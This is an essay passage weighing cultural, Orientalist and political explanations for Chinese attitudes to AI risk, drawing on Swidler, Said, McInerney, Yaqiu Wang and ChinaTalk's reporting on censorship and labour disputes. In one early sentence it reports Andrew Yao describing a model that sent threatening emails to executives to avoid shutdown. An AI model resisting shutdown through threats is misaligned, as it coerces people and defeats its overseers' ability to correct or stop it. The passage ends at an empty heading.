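Some prominent people in China also doubt that AI is as useful as its promoters claim. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects their statements. Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that if every province builds up its own AI industry, the result could be overcapacity and bad debts. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complained that people exaggerate isolated successes. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the internet regulator, said that large language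 models were still far from being real production tools. The economist Wu Xiaoying saw heavy investment in AI but no matching rise in productivity, and Cai Fang, who studies labour, warned that the benefits of technical progress do not trickle down to employment. In July 2025, President Xi asked officials whether every province should really be developing AI, computing power and new energy vehicles.

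These doubts are evidence that China is not uniformly enthusiastic about AI, but few of them concern catastrophe. Someone who thinks language models barely work has less reason to fear that they will take over. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award, is a clearer counterexample to the claim that people in China are calm about AI risk. He spoke of the "existential risks" of large models and described one that sent threatening emails to company executives to try to avoid being shut down. Zeng Yi hopes for symbiosis but also fears that AI will surpass humans in intelligence. Fu does not measure how common any of these opinions are.

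### What a cultural claim must specify

A defender of the cultural explanation can reply that it is a claim about averages. Chinese respondents can be more positive about AI on average than American ones, even if Chinese philosophers disagree about it. This is a good reply, and it means that examples of worried Chinese scientists can't refute the cultural explanation on their own. But the difference in averages is what needs explaining, and calling it cultural adds nothing until someone says which part of the culture produced it.

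The defender can also say that a culture is a stock of ideas, which people share even when they use it to reach different conclusions. The American sociologist Swidler (1986) developed this view in *Culture in Action*. She argued that a culture works like a "tool kit" of symbols, stories, rituals and world-views, from which people choose different pieces for different problems. Sociologists had usually assumed instead that a culture gives people their ultimate values, which direct what they do. Swidler pointed out that every real culture contains conflicting advice. For example, a reader of the Bible can find a passage to justify almost any act, and proverbs tend to come in pairs that give opposite advice.

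Her example was a debate about why poor young Americans stayed poor. Some scholars said the reason was different values, but in surveys these young people said they valued education and intended to go to college, as middle-class youths did. Swidler thought the two groups differed in skills, habits and know-how. A poor young man might want a middle-class career but not know how to behave in the settings that lead to one.

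This version of the cultural explanation withstands the charge of essentialism. Chinese and American people might care equally about human survival and still react differently to AI, because Americans know many stories about machines that rebel and Chinese people know many about a poor country catching up. It is also a weaker explanation, because a cultural tool kit does not determine which tool a person uses. A Chinese reader can draw on Zhuangzi's warning about the well, on his advice to adapt to change, and now also on Asimov's robot stories.

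Swidler gives a warning from her own field. The German sociologist Max Weber argued that religious ideas helped set the economic paths of whole societies, and that other-worldly and mystical religion led people away from rational economic activity. He applied this approach to China and India. Later scholars kept finding equivalents of the Protestant work ethic in societies Weber would have considered averse to such activity, including Japan, and each discovery made it harder to believe that Protestantism had been the cause.

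Swidler also thinks that culture works differently in settled and unsettled times. In settled times, culture influences people through habits and common sense that they hardly notice. During great upheavals, explicit ideologies guide people's actions directly, and circumstances determine which ideologies last. China has gone through a revolution and rapid industrialisation within living memory, so on her account we should look at modern ideologies of progress, including the Party's, before the *Zhuangzi*.

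Anyone making a testable cultural claim would have to specify who holds the idea. Song's evidence is about philosophers. Engineers at a Chinese AI company may have read far more science fiction than Confucius, and the Zhihu users in Mao's study took some of their fears from American stories. A tradition cannot calm people who have barely read its texts unless it reaches them another way, such as through school, family customs or television.

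Anyone making the claim would also have to explain how the idea affects those people. It might make a war between humans and machines hard to imagine. If so, people who have never heard of the scenario should be calm, and some should become worried once someone explains it to them. Or perhaps officials use old phrases such as "harmony" to make policies they chose for other reasons sound better, in which case the policies would be the same without the phrases.

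Finally, anyone offering a cultural explanation would have to say whom they are comparing. Swidler notes that we usually turn to culture when groups act differently in the same circumstances, or when a group keeps its habits after its circumstances change, as immigrants often do. Chinese and American office workers live in different circumstances, so a better comparison would be between Chinese emigrants in, say, Canada and their neighbours of the same age and occupation.

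Swidler also suggests a way to tell her theory from the older one about values. If culture is a tool kit, old people and those who have had little contact with other cultures should be the most traditional, because learning new ways is hardest for them. If culture works through values, the richest and most powerful should resist change the most, because they have the most resources to defend what they value. If the tool-kit version of the cultural explanation is right, calm about AI should be greatest among older Chinese people who have seen few foreign films and read little foreign news. If young professionals who use AI every day are calmer, their calm probably has another source.

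## The objection from Orientalism

Another objection to the cultural explanation is that Western writers have for three centuries described China as the opposite of whatever they took the West to be, and that the serene Chinese attitude to AI is one more such description. Hardly anyone has made this objection about AI catastrophe. The scholars who developed it were writing about colonial scholarship, science fiction, Huawei and American talk of an AI race, so it is not obvious how much of it applies.

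### Said and the European picture of China

Edward Said wrote mainly about how Westerners described the Middle East and North Africa. In the podcast episode *Fighting Fears and Fantasies of East Asia (and AI)*, Drage and McInerney explain his argument that Western academics portrayed the East as backward, feminine and barbaric, and the West as modern and progressive. On this account, readers learned little about the East from the portrayal, but it helped them think well of themselves.

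In a passage of *Orientalism* reproduced by The Victorian Web, Said treats Orientalism as a "discourse" and not just a prejudice. He borrows the term from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. A discourse is, roughly, a body of statements, experts and institutions that determines what counts as knowledge of a subject. Said argues that Europeans used this discourse to manage the Orient and even to "produce" it, and that nobody could write about the Orient without running into the limits it imposed.

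Something similar could happen in reporting on AI. Suppose a journalist who has read that the Chinese are contemplative visits a laboratory in Beijing. Thirty engineers talk to her about chips and salaries, and one quotes Laozi. She opens her article with Laozi because her readers will recognise him as Chinese. The next journalist reads her article before visiting and also writes about Laozi. Neither journalist has lied, but readers now have two articles that connect AI in China with Laozi.

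European thinkers were generalising about China long before the debate over AI risk. *The Repetition of China* (2025), an essay in the Made in China Journal, contrasts Voltaire with Hegel. Voltaire admired China as a country of Confucian ethics and officials chosen on merit, and used it to criticise European monarchy and the Church. Hegel thought Chinese society was stuck in a "patriarchal" stage, in which tradition and ritual suppressed the individual. Although they reached opposite judgments, both arguments depended on treating China as a single thing that differed from Europe.

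Leibniz fits the pattern less well. He noticed that the hexagrams of the *I Ching*, figures made of six broken or unbroken lines, matched the ones and zeroes of his own binary arithmetic. He took this as evidence that the same divine reason was at work everywhere, and he admired the Chinese for resembling him. Old European writing about China did not always look for contrasts, so a critic has to show that a particular claim does.

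### From Japan to China

In Said's account, the West imagined an Orient stuck in the past. That image fit Japan poorly in the 1980s, when Japanese companies were selling cars and televisions to Americans. Morley and Robins took up this case in *Techno-orientalism* (1992) and in a book three years later. If the future was technological and technology had become Japanese, they reasoned, then the future was apparently Japanese too, and Westerners could no longer assume that modernity belonged to them. Many Westerners coped by finding a new reason to look down on the Japanese. They stopped calling them backward and began to imagine them as technologically advanced but cold and machine-like.

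In *Technologizing Orientalism*, the introduction to a 2015 essay collection, Roh, Huang and Niu trace this way of thinking to Dr. Fu Manchu, a villain the British author Sax Rohmer introduced in 1912. In one story he kidnaps European engineers, which implies that China has none of its own. In another he commands "all the resources of science, past and present". Roh, Huang and Niu therefore define techno-Orientalism broadly enough to include portrayals of Asians as having either too little technology or too much.

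Roh and colleagues date the shift from Japan to China to the 1990s, when China became a serious competitor in trade. They write that Japan "creates technology, but China is the technology", meaning that Americans saw China as a human factory with endless rows of workers. Companies such as DeepSeek have since made that contrast look dated. But the timing supports the critics, because American worries about foreign competition moved from Japan to China between 1985 and 1995 without a matching change in the two countries' Confucian traditions. The support would be stronger if Roh and colleagues had counted films and novels, not just picked ones that illustrate the pattern.

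Mahoney (2022), in *China's Rise as an Advanced Technological Society*, divides Western views of China into three successive forms of Orientalism. "Classical" Orientalism, the kind Said described, lasted from the early 1800s until China's market reforms began in 1978. Westerners saw China as backward, which helped to excuse colonial aggression. Under "Sinological Orientalism", a term from the scholar Daniel Vukovich, they still saw China as inferior but expected it to become a liberal democracy or collapse. Mahoney thinks "Digital Orientalism", a term from Maximilian Mayer, replaced this view in about 2017. Westerners now believe that China will not become like them and that its technology threatens them.

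In this account, Western opinion moves from contempt through condescension to fear, and the West remains the standard throughout. But Digital Orientalism is fear of Chinese technology, and does not include the belief that Chinese people don't fear AI. That belief is often admiring, and closer to Voltaire's view of China. Mahoney comes closest to the subject in an aside, where he says that Americans commonly "cry loudly of potential threats", while in China it is generally taboo to do so unless the threats can be countered. He cites no source for this. If he is right, a Chinese official who says little about AI catastrophe may be worried but have no remedy to announce.

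Mahoney teaches in Shanghai and is sympathetic to the party-state. He wonders whether the Communist Party might be the "human face" that masters the machines for the greater good, and he praises the zero-Covid lockdowns, which the government abandoned six months after his article appeared. He says he has not discussed whether fear of Chinese technology is justified, so his history cannot show that the fear is unjustified. He also describes the Chinese as "a people and system with little tolerance for chaos", a generalisation he would probably object to from a Western journalist.

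### American talk of an AI race

Kerry McInerney, a researcher at Cambridge, studies how Americans talk about an AI race with China. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, she argues that racial ideas shape this talk in two ways. People who talk of a race treat the United States and China as opposed civilisations, which makes cooperation look hopeless. They also draw on the "Yellow Peril", the old fear that Asians would overrun the West, and now imagine them doing so with AI. McInerney does not study attitudes to AI in China, and her work contains no evidence about them.

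In an earlier essay, *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, McInerney quotes an American government commission's 2021 statement that the "AI competition is also a values competition". She connects this language with the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued in a 1993 essay that conflicts between civilisations are harder to settle than political or economic ones. His reason was that people can change sides in an argument about policy, but they can't change their answer to "what are you?", which is the question in a clash of civilisations.

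Strong cultural explanations of Chinese calm have the same structure, since they trace the calm to what people in China are.

The commission's words do not necessarily reflect all this history. An American official can object to the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, without believing anything about civilisations. McInerney accepts this, saying that she does not defend the Chinese state's AI policies in any way and that concern about its use of AI for repression is urgent and necessary. She objects to treating the state, the people and the civilisation as one thing.

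Some of those who talk this way have money at stake. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the American military, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) opens with this remark. On the podcast, McInerney says that large technology companies use such language to win government funding and resist regulation.

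She also argues there that Westerners who criticise China as a human factory often treat mass production as an "output of culture", although it came from particular political and economic circumstances, and that people make the same mistake about AI policy. On this view, if the Chinese government promotes AI in schools and newspapers and people then tell a pollster that they like AI, a foreign reader may attribute their answers to Confucianism rather than to the government's promotion.

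### The serene sage and the unfeeling rival

Western writing about AI contains two different pictures of China. In one, a people raised on Daoism accepts thinking machines as part of nature and sees no reason to panic. In the other, a regimented nation builds whatever will give it an advantage, regardless of who gets hurt. Although only the first is flattering, both give 1.4 billion people a single temperament and define it by a supposed contrast with Westerners.

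The stereotypes of the Chinese sage and the Chinese rival both imply that China cannot be frightened by AI, and so would not sign a treaty out of fear. An American who believes either one has a reason to think that warning China about AI is pointless. The charge of Orientalism made against talk of an AI race therefore also applies to explanations of Chinese calm.

Admiration for China can also be Orientalist. An essay on the website of the journal Positions Politics discusses "Sinofuturism", a fascination with China as a place where the future has already arrived. Critics say that Sinofuturism keeps the Orientalist idea that China and the West live in different times, but puts China ahead instead of behind.

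Still, the two pictures are not equally harmful. McInerney mentions the China Initiative, an American programme against economic espionage that began in 2018. She says that about 88 percent of the people it prosecuted were of Chinese origin and that very few of the cases ended in conviction. No one has shown that the picture of the serene sage has ended anyone's career. It is more likely to lead to bad policy, if negotiators never raise a danger because they assume the other side cannot see it.

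### Orientalist or merely mistaken

A claim such as "The Chinese do not fear superintelligence, because Daoism has taught them to accept change" could be wrong without being Orientalist, or the reverse, so whether it is accurate and whether it is Orientalist need separate answers.

The phrase "the Chinese" includes Christians, Marxists and Zhao Tingyang, who wants engineers to build a bomb into AI systems. "Has taught them" gives no date, so the sentence would fit the year 1200 as well as 2026. It also implies that Westerners are afraid because they never learned to accept change. These features make the sentence Orientalist in Said's sense, even if the writer means it as praise. The writer can also protect it from evidence by saying that a Chinese scientist who signs a letter calling for a pause in AI development has become Westernised.

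Whether the sentence is false is an empirical question. Researchers would have to ask people in China whether they fear superintelligence, and then find out whether Daoist ideas explain their answers. Those ideas could conceivably explain them.

By contrast, there is nothing Orientalist about the claim that people in Sichuan who worship at Daoist temples worry less about losing control of AI than their neighbours do because of what the priests teach. It specifies a group, a comparison and a way for the idea to reach people, and a modest survey could disprove it. The claim may well be mistaken. Perhaps the worshippers are older and have never heard of the danger.

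The same kind of claim can be made about Westerners, as in "Westerners fear superintelligence because Christianity has taught them to expect the end of the world." Most Western readers would ask which Westerners, and think of an atheist they know who fears AI or a churchgoer who does not. The same question applies to claims about "the Chinese" and to political explanations, which can stereotype people as obedient. Song mostly passes this test, except where she generalises beyond the philosophers she knows.

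### "Asian values"

In the early 1990s, leaders in Singapore, China and other Asian countries also made claims about Asian character, arguing that their societies had distinctive "Asian values" and should not have to meet Western standards of human rights. Xiaorong Li, in *"Asian Values" and the Universality of Human Rights*, finds it ironic that leaders of prosperous Asian countries insisted that Asia was incommensurably different from the West, after nineteenth-century Orientalists had called Asians mysterious and backward.

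The governments said that rights depend on a country's history and culture, that Asians put the community before the individual, and that people need food and clothing before they need a free press. China's 1991 white paper on human rights said that eating their fill and dressing warmly were the "fundamental demands" of a people who had long suffered cold and hunger. It added that human rights were largely a matter for each state.

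Xiaorong Li replies that Asia is too diverse to have one view of rights, and that the leaders were inconsistent because they had embraced capitalist markets and consumer culture without asking whether these were Asian. Li also accuses them of the "genetic fallacy", the mistake of judging an idea by where it came from. If there are good reasons to protect free expression in Asia, it does not matter that the idea of such a right came from the West.

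Her most important objection is that defenders of Asian values equate the community with the state, and the state with whoever currently governs it. On this view, a critic of the government is an enemy of the people. She argues that a sincere Confucian would see little of the Confucian ideal of social harmony in censorship, detention without trial and military curfews.

Xiaorong Li was writing about human rights, but this objection also applies well to claims about Chinese attitudes to AI risk. Anyone who assumes that the leadership, the newspapers and the public share one view will mistake silenced critics for people who aren't worried.

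### "Chinese wisdom" and harmony

Self-Orientalism can begin abroad. Roh and colleagues describe research by Kumiko Sato on *nihonjinron*, a body of writing about what makes the Japanese unique. It had served Japanese imperialism and lost its standing after the surrender in 1945. In the 1980s, cyberpunk made Japan look like the future, which Sato argues helped revive the idea. Some Japanese readers took the flattering image of their nation in American novels as confirmation that the Japanese had always been special.

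Chinese leaders appeal to civilisation as well. President Xi told the Party congress in 2017 that China was offering "Chinese wisdom" for solving humanity's problems. E-International Relations' *Civilization, China and Digital Technology* says that civilisation matters a great deal to China's leaders, and traces the idea of China as a "civilizational state" to Chinese intellectuals and then to Martin Jacques, a British Marxist who promoted it. In 2021 the education ministry issued guidelines for putting more traditional culture into school textbooks.

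The eight official Chinese AI principles that Fung and Etienne compared with European ones begin with harmony, and Huawei calls its operating system HarmonyOS in English. But people in China do not always take such language at face value. After President Hu Jintao made a "harmonious society" an official goal in the 2000s, internet users joked that censors had "harmonised" deleted posts.

People also use old images to make arguments that have little to do with old beliefs. According to Bequelin's essay in The Ideas Letter, a popular Chinese post after DeepSeek's success called the company's model a "demon-revealing mirror" held up to American monopoly. In folklore, such a mirror shows a disguised spirit in its true form. The post mocked American export controls, and its use of the image is not evidence of what anyone in China thinks a powerful AI might do.

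Official appeals to tradition may still shape attitudes, because a national self-image can influence people even if historians can show that officials invented it. If children learn at school that Chinese culture is at peace with technology, some of them may grow up feeling at peace with it. Culture would then be a real cause of their calm, but that culture would have originated in textbooks rather than with Laozi, and a later education minister could change it.

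In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong warns that people with bad intentions can use culture to escape ethical demands on AI. They can say that the local culture lacks a value, such as privacy, or has a conflicting one, such as a belief that state intervention is good. One answer is to govern AI by human rights, as a universal framework enforceable everywhere.

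Wong thinks the usual version of this answer is incomplete because its supporters have neglected cultural differences, which human rights theorists have long recognised as important. As a result, the framework may not apply straightforwardly outside the West. Wong argues that supporters of human rights need to consider cultural values for both philosophical and practical reasons. Those who cite the paper against every mention of Chinese values therefore misread it, since Wong does not claim that culture is only an excuse.

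Wong's examples concern privacy and state power, but a company could make a similar excuse about catastrophic risk. It might say that it publishes no tests for dangerous abilities because Chinese users do not share Western anxieties. Xiaorong Li provides a good reply by separating where a value comes from, where people can put it into practice, and whether it is valid. Western writers may have been the first to worry about losing control of AI, and regulators may find it easier to act on that worry in some countries than in others, but whether the danger is real depends on what AI systems can do.

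### How much the objection proves

Xiaorong Li's point about the genetic fallacy also applies to critics of Orientalism. A claim can originate with Voltaire, appeal to a Western audience and still be correct. Gillespie and colleagues found the gap between Chinese and American respondents by asking people in both countries the same question. The charge of Orientalism is about how writers explain that gap, and critics weaken their case if they suggest that Westerners invented it.

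The history of a cultural explanation still has some value as evidence. Western writers have confidently described the Chinese as models of reason, prisoners of ritual, cheap labour and technological conquerors. These descriptions cannot all have captured a fixed national character. If people keep reaching incompatible conclusions by the same method, we should trust the method less and ask for better evidence when someone uses it to explain attitudes to AI. A good survey would provide such evidence, regardless of what earlier writers believed.

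The critics face a harder problem because many Chinese thinkers make cultural claims themselves. In *Conversation with Chen-Ning Yang*, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist says that Confucian culture values hard work and patience and puts family and country before the individual, and he believes this culture is "very closely connected" to China's rapid growth. One interviewer asks whether the tradition is too conservative, and warns that too much conservatism may slow science. When Kang Youwei wrote that Chinese weakness had nothing to do with philosophy, he was answering other Chinese intellectuals, who were looking for the causes of that weakness in their own civilisation.

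Critics can reply that these people are repeating Western stereotypes about themselves. This is sometimes true, as the Japanese case suggests, but it is condescending as a general reply. Said complained that because of Orientalism the Orient was not "a free subject of thought or action". A critic who assumes that any Chinese scholar who mentions Confucius is only repeating Western ideas is also refusing to treat that scholar as someone who thinks freely. It is fairer to ask Yang for the same evidence one would ask of an American. He has experience of his culture because he is Chinese, but he can't know from that experience how much of China's growth the culture caused.

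Even people who want to leave Orientalism behind find it hard to avoid contrasts between countries. In RADII's interview *Beyond Techno-Orientalism*, Xiaowei R. Wang of Logic magazine speaks of an underlying pragmatism in the Chinese approach to development and connects the origins of science in the American tradition with religion. Wang also links the pragmatism to one-party rule, a more recent source than the classics. Such contrasts are not Orientalist in themselves, and explaining the source of the difference makes them more useful.

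Treating Western fear of AI as the norm is also parochial, because that fear has its own sources. An excerpt published by Urbanomic traces some of them to European stories about magic. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), compared machines to magic that "grants you what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". One of his examples was Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to do his chores and cannot stop it from flooding the house. Another was "The Monkey's Paw", in which a family wishes for money and receives it as an insurance payment for their son's death.

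The excerpt interprets philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, as expressing the same worry. A very clever machine might therefore pursue something stupid or terrible. If people learned to fear this partly from stories about brooms and wishes, someone who grew up with other stories might never have learned to fear it.

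The Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui goes further in his 2016 book *The Question Concerning Technology in China*. He denies that technology is one universal thing that some cultures welcome and others resist. He uses the word "cosmotechnics" for the way a culture connects making things with its view of the universe and of right conduct. Hui points out that Chinese mythology has no rebellion like that of Prometheus, who steals fire from the gods in Greek myth and suffers for it. In the *Zhuangzi*, a butcher keeps his knife sharp for nineteen years by following the natural gaps in the ox, and he cares about the Dao, not the knife. Someone who thinks of skill this way might not begin by asking whether tools will revolt.

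Hui's argument gives the cultural explanation limited support, because he also thinks that China has lost much of this way of thinking. After the Opium Wars of the mid-1800s, Chinese reformers hurriedly adopted Western technology to defend the country, and in his view this broke the old connection between tools and the Dao. He wants to rethink that connection, but warns against turning it into nationalism. If he is right about the break, the old connection cannot explain why engineers in Shenzhen are calm about AI today. His argument is also philosophical, and he has not surveyed engineers.

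The magical origins of Western fear do not make it foolish, either. Wiener warned about machines that pursue a badly stated goal exactly as stated, and such a machine would be as dangerous in China as in the West. Chinese readers also have their own stories to draw on. In a myth that Bequelin retells, ten suns rise at once and scorch the earth until the archer Hou Yi shoots down nine of them. Bequelin uses the myth to suggest that people should perhaps shoot down the extra suns they have created.

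Said wrote that Orientalism "has less to do with the Orient than it does with 'our' world", and objections based on his work have the same limit. They can explain why Western readers like to hear that the Chinese are serene, but not why so many people in China told Gillespie and colleagues that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks.

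## The political explanation: censorship, civil society and company founders

A political alternative to the cultural explanation holds that people in China show little alarm about AI because censors delete criticism, the government has broken up the groups that might organise protest, and people fear reprisals. Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, sets out the argument behind her phrase "control, not consent" in a June 2026 article for Lawfare.

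She accepts that many Chinese users are pragmatic and will readily adopt a useful, affordable tool, and that some complaints appear in public, such as those about scams and lost jobs. But she argues that people with deeper objections have few safe ways to voice them and no independent way to press the government to respond.

### Censored criticism

Some of the censorship she describes is about AI itself. Censors have removed articles in which writers urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. None of these complaints was about AI causing a catastrophe.

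Her main example of a silenced critic is Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University. China Digital Times' *Lao Dongyan* recounts how she noticed the spread of facial recognition in 2019, when a coffee machine at her university began offering discounts to people who paid with their facial data. In her widely shared essay on the Beijing subway that October, she argued that the government in effect controls any personal data a company controls. The next year she led a group of homeowners who opposed compulsory face scans at the entrance to their gated community.

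The reprisals Yaqiu Wang describes came later. In May 2022 censors deleted Lao's post about pandemic surveillance on Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter, but she posted about it again two days later, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete post hitting out at mass, high-tech pandemic surveillance*. That September her followers found her account empty. Stella Chen of the South China Morning Post noted that this was a month before a Party congress, but that nobody knew how or why the account had been emptied. In 2024 Lao compared a planned national internet ID with the health apps that had restricted people's movements during the pandemic. Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan* reports that censors removed the post and muted her account for 90 days.

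Lao had more than 400,000 followers when her account was emptied and 800,000 when the censors muted her two years later. So there was a large audience in China for this kind of criticism, but a less prominent critic might see what happened to her and decide to keep quiet.

Censors also punish pessimism that has no political demand attached. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported that Weibo blocked three accounts in June 2023 for offences that included "hyping up the unemployment rate", and that the financial journalist Wu Xiaobo, who had 4.7 million followers, was banned at the same time. In September 2025 the internet regulator began a campaign whose targets included content that spreads panic or exaggerates negative feelings. Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* (2025) describes three influencers who lost access or reach around that time.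 One had filmed how little food a 78-year-old woman could buy with her monthly pension. Another told students which degrees paid best, and the third praised single life. The censors gave no reasons, and two of the three later returned.

A popular video about machines wiping out humanity could easily count as spreading panic under such rules. But this is a guess, since the influencers' offences had nothing to do with AI.

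### No group to join

Yaqiu Wang writes that digital rights groups, unions, environmentalists and parents in the United States all campaign against some use of AI, and that some parents have sued chatbot companies over their children's suicides. The Chinese government has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists since Xi Jinping came to power in 2012. A worker in China who is worried about AI can complain online but has no independent union to join. AI makes organising even harder, because facial recognition and automated monitoring help the police see who is meeting whom.

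China's official unions have about 300 million members on paper, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, a 2026 report based on interviews with experts and ordinary people. All the unions belong to a single federation within the Party apparatus, and company branches often act more like a personnel department than like workers' representatives. When workers in Shenzhen tried to organise independently in 2018, the government jailed people. Eli Friedman, a sociologist at Cornell University, told ChinaTalk that the federation's officials have an impossible job because the state tells them to represent workers but forbids them to confront management or lead a strike.

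But the lack of organisations does not explain every absence of protest. Data centres have become a political issue in many American towns, while people in China hardly discuss them. ChinaTalk gives several reasons, including that the United States is building more of them and that Chinese homeowners have weaker property rights, so a single owner cannot hold up a project by refusing to sell. A student who did field research in Guizhou, a province with many data centres, found that most residents were indifferent and told her the centres had "pretty much no impact to ordinary people like us". If the residents meant it, independent environmental groups would have had trouble recruiting them.

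This part of the argument explains the lack of a Chinese movement against AI catastrophe better than it explains a lack of worry. MIRI can campaign openly in Washington against building superhuman AI, but a Chinese citizen who agreed with MIRI could not start a similar organisation without official approval. A foreign journalist looking for campaigners in China would therefore find few, however many people agreed with MIRI.

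### Founders who keep quiet

Yaqiu Wang observes that American AI executives often speak as if they were designing a civilisation, while Chinese founders say little about what AI is for. She quotes the technology analyst Afra Wang, who calls AI in China an instrument of the state and adds that "the instrument does not get to interpret itself". Among Chinese founders, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely gives interviews, and Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree, says in every interview that he builds humanoid robots because it makes money.

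In her view, founders learned this caution from what happened to others. Her most famous example is Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, who criticised China's financial regulators in 2020. She says he disappeared from public view for five years, but he spoke to rural teachers by video link in January 2021 and attended a meeting between Xi and business leaders in February 2025. Still, he was no longer China's most outspoken businessman, and other founders could see that his criticism of the regulators was the reason.

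Her most recent example is Manus, which makes an AI agent. The company moved its office from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and in December Meta announced that it was buying Manus, as Fortune (2026) recounts. The price was $2 billion. In March 2026 China's top planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules, and told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The agency blocked the sale the following month in a one-line statement. The Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) attributes the decision to apparent concern about the transfer of advanced technology. By September Manus was operating independently again under its original founders, as TechNode's *Manus resumes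 independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports.

Xiao and Ji got into trouble for trying to sell a company to Americans, and nobody accused them of discussing the dangers of AI. Their case shows how much power the state has over founders, which may well make all of them more careful, but it is weak evidence that the state punishes founders for discussing catastrophe. Ma's case is closer, because he was punished after a speech, but that speech was about banks and financial regulation.

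Founders are also less silent than Yaqiu Wang suggests. ChinaTalk reports that in August 2025 Wang Xingxing, her example of a man who talks only about money, told reporters that he favoured taxing what robots produce. He imagined a company sending robots to farm wasteland and giving the state a share of the crop. Cai Lei, a former vice president of the retailer JD.com, replied that such a tax would take resources from companies in the race for technological leadership. The two men were arguing publicly about a large question, who should benefit from AI. Both stayed within safe limits, since Wang Xingxing wanted to give the state more revenue and Cai wanted to help it win the technological race.

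### Enthusiasm as defence and performance

In April 2026 a commentator on Chinese social media went further and questioned whether the enthusiasm is genuine. On Bilibili and Xiaohongshu, two platforms where young city-dwellers discuss work, the commentator found mostly dread of losing entry-level office jobs. The commentator argues that people take AI courses out of fear, and that they tell bosses and colleagues, and probably international surveys, that they are excited about AI so as not to seem backward.

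The commentator also credits American "doomers" with giving ordinary people words for their fears and connecting those fears with a public argument. In the commentator's view, Chinese anxiety is at least as intense but stays fragmented, partly because the political setting does not reward prominent people for voicing it. Chinese platforms received orders to remove the commentator's essay introducing the American backlash against AI to Chinese readers.

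ChinaTalk's interviews support the first half of this. Selena Guo, who studies technology and society at the advisory firm China Policy, said most people fear that someone who has learned the latest AI tool will be hired in their place. She thinks this fear leads them to compare themselves with other workers rather than act together. That would weaken collective protest even without censorship.

The survey answers are less clearly a performance. An employee has good reason to look keen in front of a manager, but less reason in an online questionnaire that the manager will never see. Most of the Chinese respondents in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues also admitted to some concern about AI. And someone can learn to use AI out of fear and still sincerely believe that it does her more good than harm. The dread on Bilibili is about jobs, so we cannot tell from it whether the same people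 would fear extinction if a famous scientist gave them the words to express it.

### Complaints that reach the party-state

ChinaTalk's reporters think censorship is only part of the explanation. They describe a slow exchange in which people complain online, state media take up some of the complaints, and arbitration panels and courts rule on disputes. If senior officials decide that a problem matters, regulators write rules and newspapers explain the new line.

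They first noticed this with self-driving taxis. When drivers in several places protested, the state news agency Xinhua compared people who feared the technology to a sock knitter who smashes a knitting machine. As the complaints continued, state outlets began to treat fear of automation as a legitimate problem for government. Official opinion on AI companions changed in a similar way. State media had praised them as a growing industry. After the platform Dream Island produced sexual content harmful to minors, the Shanghai authorities intervened, and in 2026 the government limited how children may use such products.

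A technology company in Hangzhou employed a man named Zhou to check sentences written by AI, until AI could do the checking too. The company then offered him a lower post, with his pay cut from 25,000 yuan a month to 15,000 (about $2,200). When he refused, it dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation. Zhou wanted more and went to arbitration, where the panel found the dismissal unlawful. The company sued and lost, then appealed and lost again. The Hangzhou municipal government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) and OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) describe the case.

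Chinese employers need a lawful reason to end a contract, such as a major change in circumstances that makes the contract impossible to continue. The Hangzhou court found that the company was neither shrinking nor in difficulty and that the contract could have continued. An arbitration panel in Beijing had earlier reached a similar result for Liu, a map-data worker whose department lost its work to automated data collection. The panel reasoned that the company could not treat the change as unforeseeable because it had chosen to adopt AI, according to Caixin Global (2026). Yicai Global's *Beijing Labor Arbitration Case Declares AI-Driven Layoffs to Be Illegal* reports that the city's labour bureau published the case in December 2025.

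Officials labelled both disputes "representative cases", examples meant to guide other courts and educate the public. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, says in The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) that people have become far more willing to go to court since the ruling.

But officials decide which cases become examples. Party committees supervise the courts, and judges learn to anticipate what their superiors want. ChinaTalk reports that the Supreme People's Court removed more than 11 million cases from its public database in three months of 2021. Employers can also get around a ruling. Reuters' *China Inc Deploys ‘Quiet’ Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026) describes companies that cut jobs quietly rather than through mass layoffs, which draw more attention.

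Official policy has still moved in the direction of the complaints. On 23 October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to "exercise prudence" about how fast they bring AI into labour-intensive industries. James Farquharson (2026) writes in *China’s AI Jobs Problem* that such a clear instruction from such a senior body is new, although the government still wants AI to spread. The complaints may have caused this change, or officials may have had their own reasons to fear unemployment.

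Yaqiu Wang also discusses the Hangzhou ruling, and treats it as an exception the state permits. She and ChinaTalk agree that the party-state makes the final decision, but differ over how much people can influence it beforehand. ChinaTalk has the better evidence where jobs are concerned. Dismissed workers can take their employers to arbitration, but such channels are of little use against catastrophic risks because nobody can sue over a disaster that has not happened.

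### Silence as evidence

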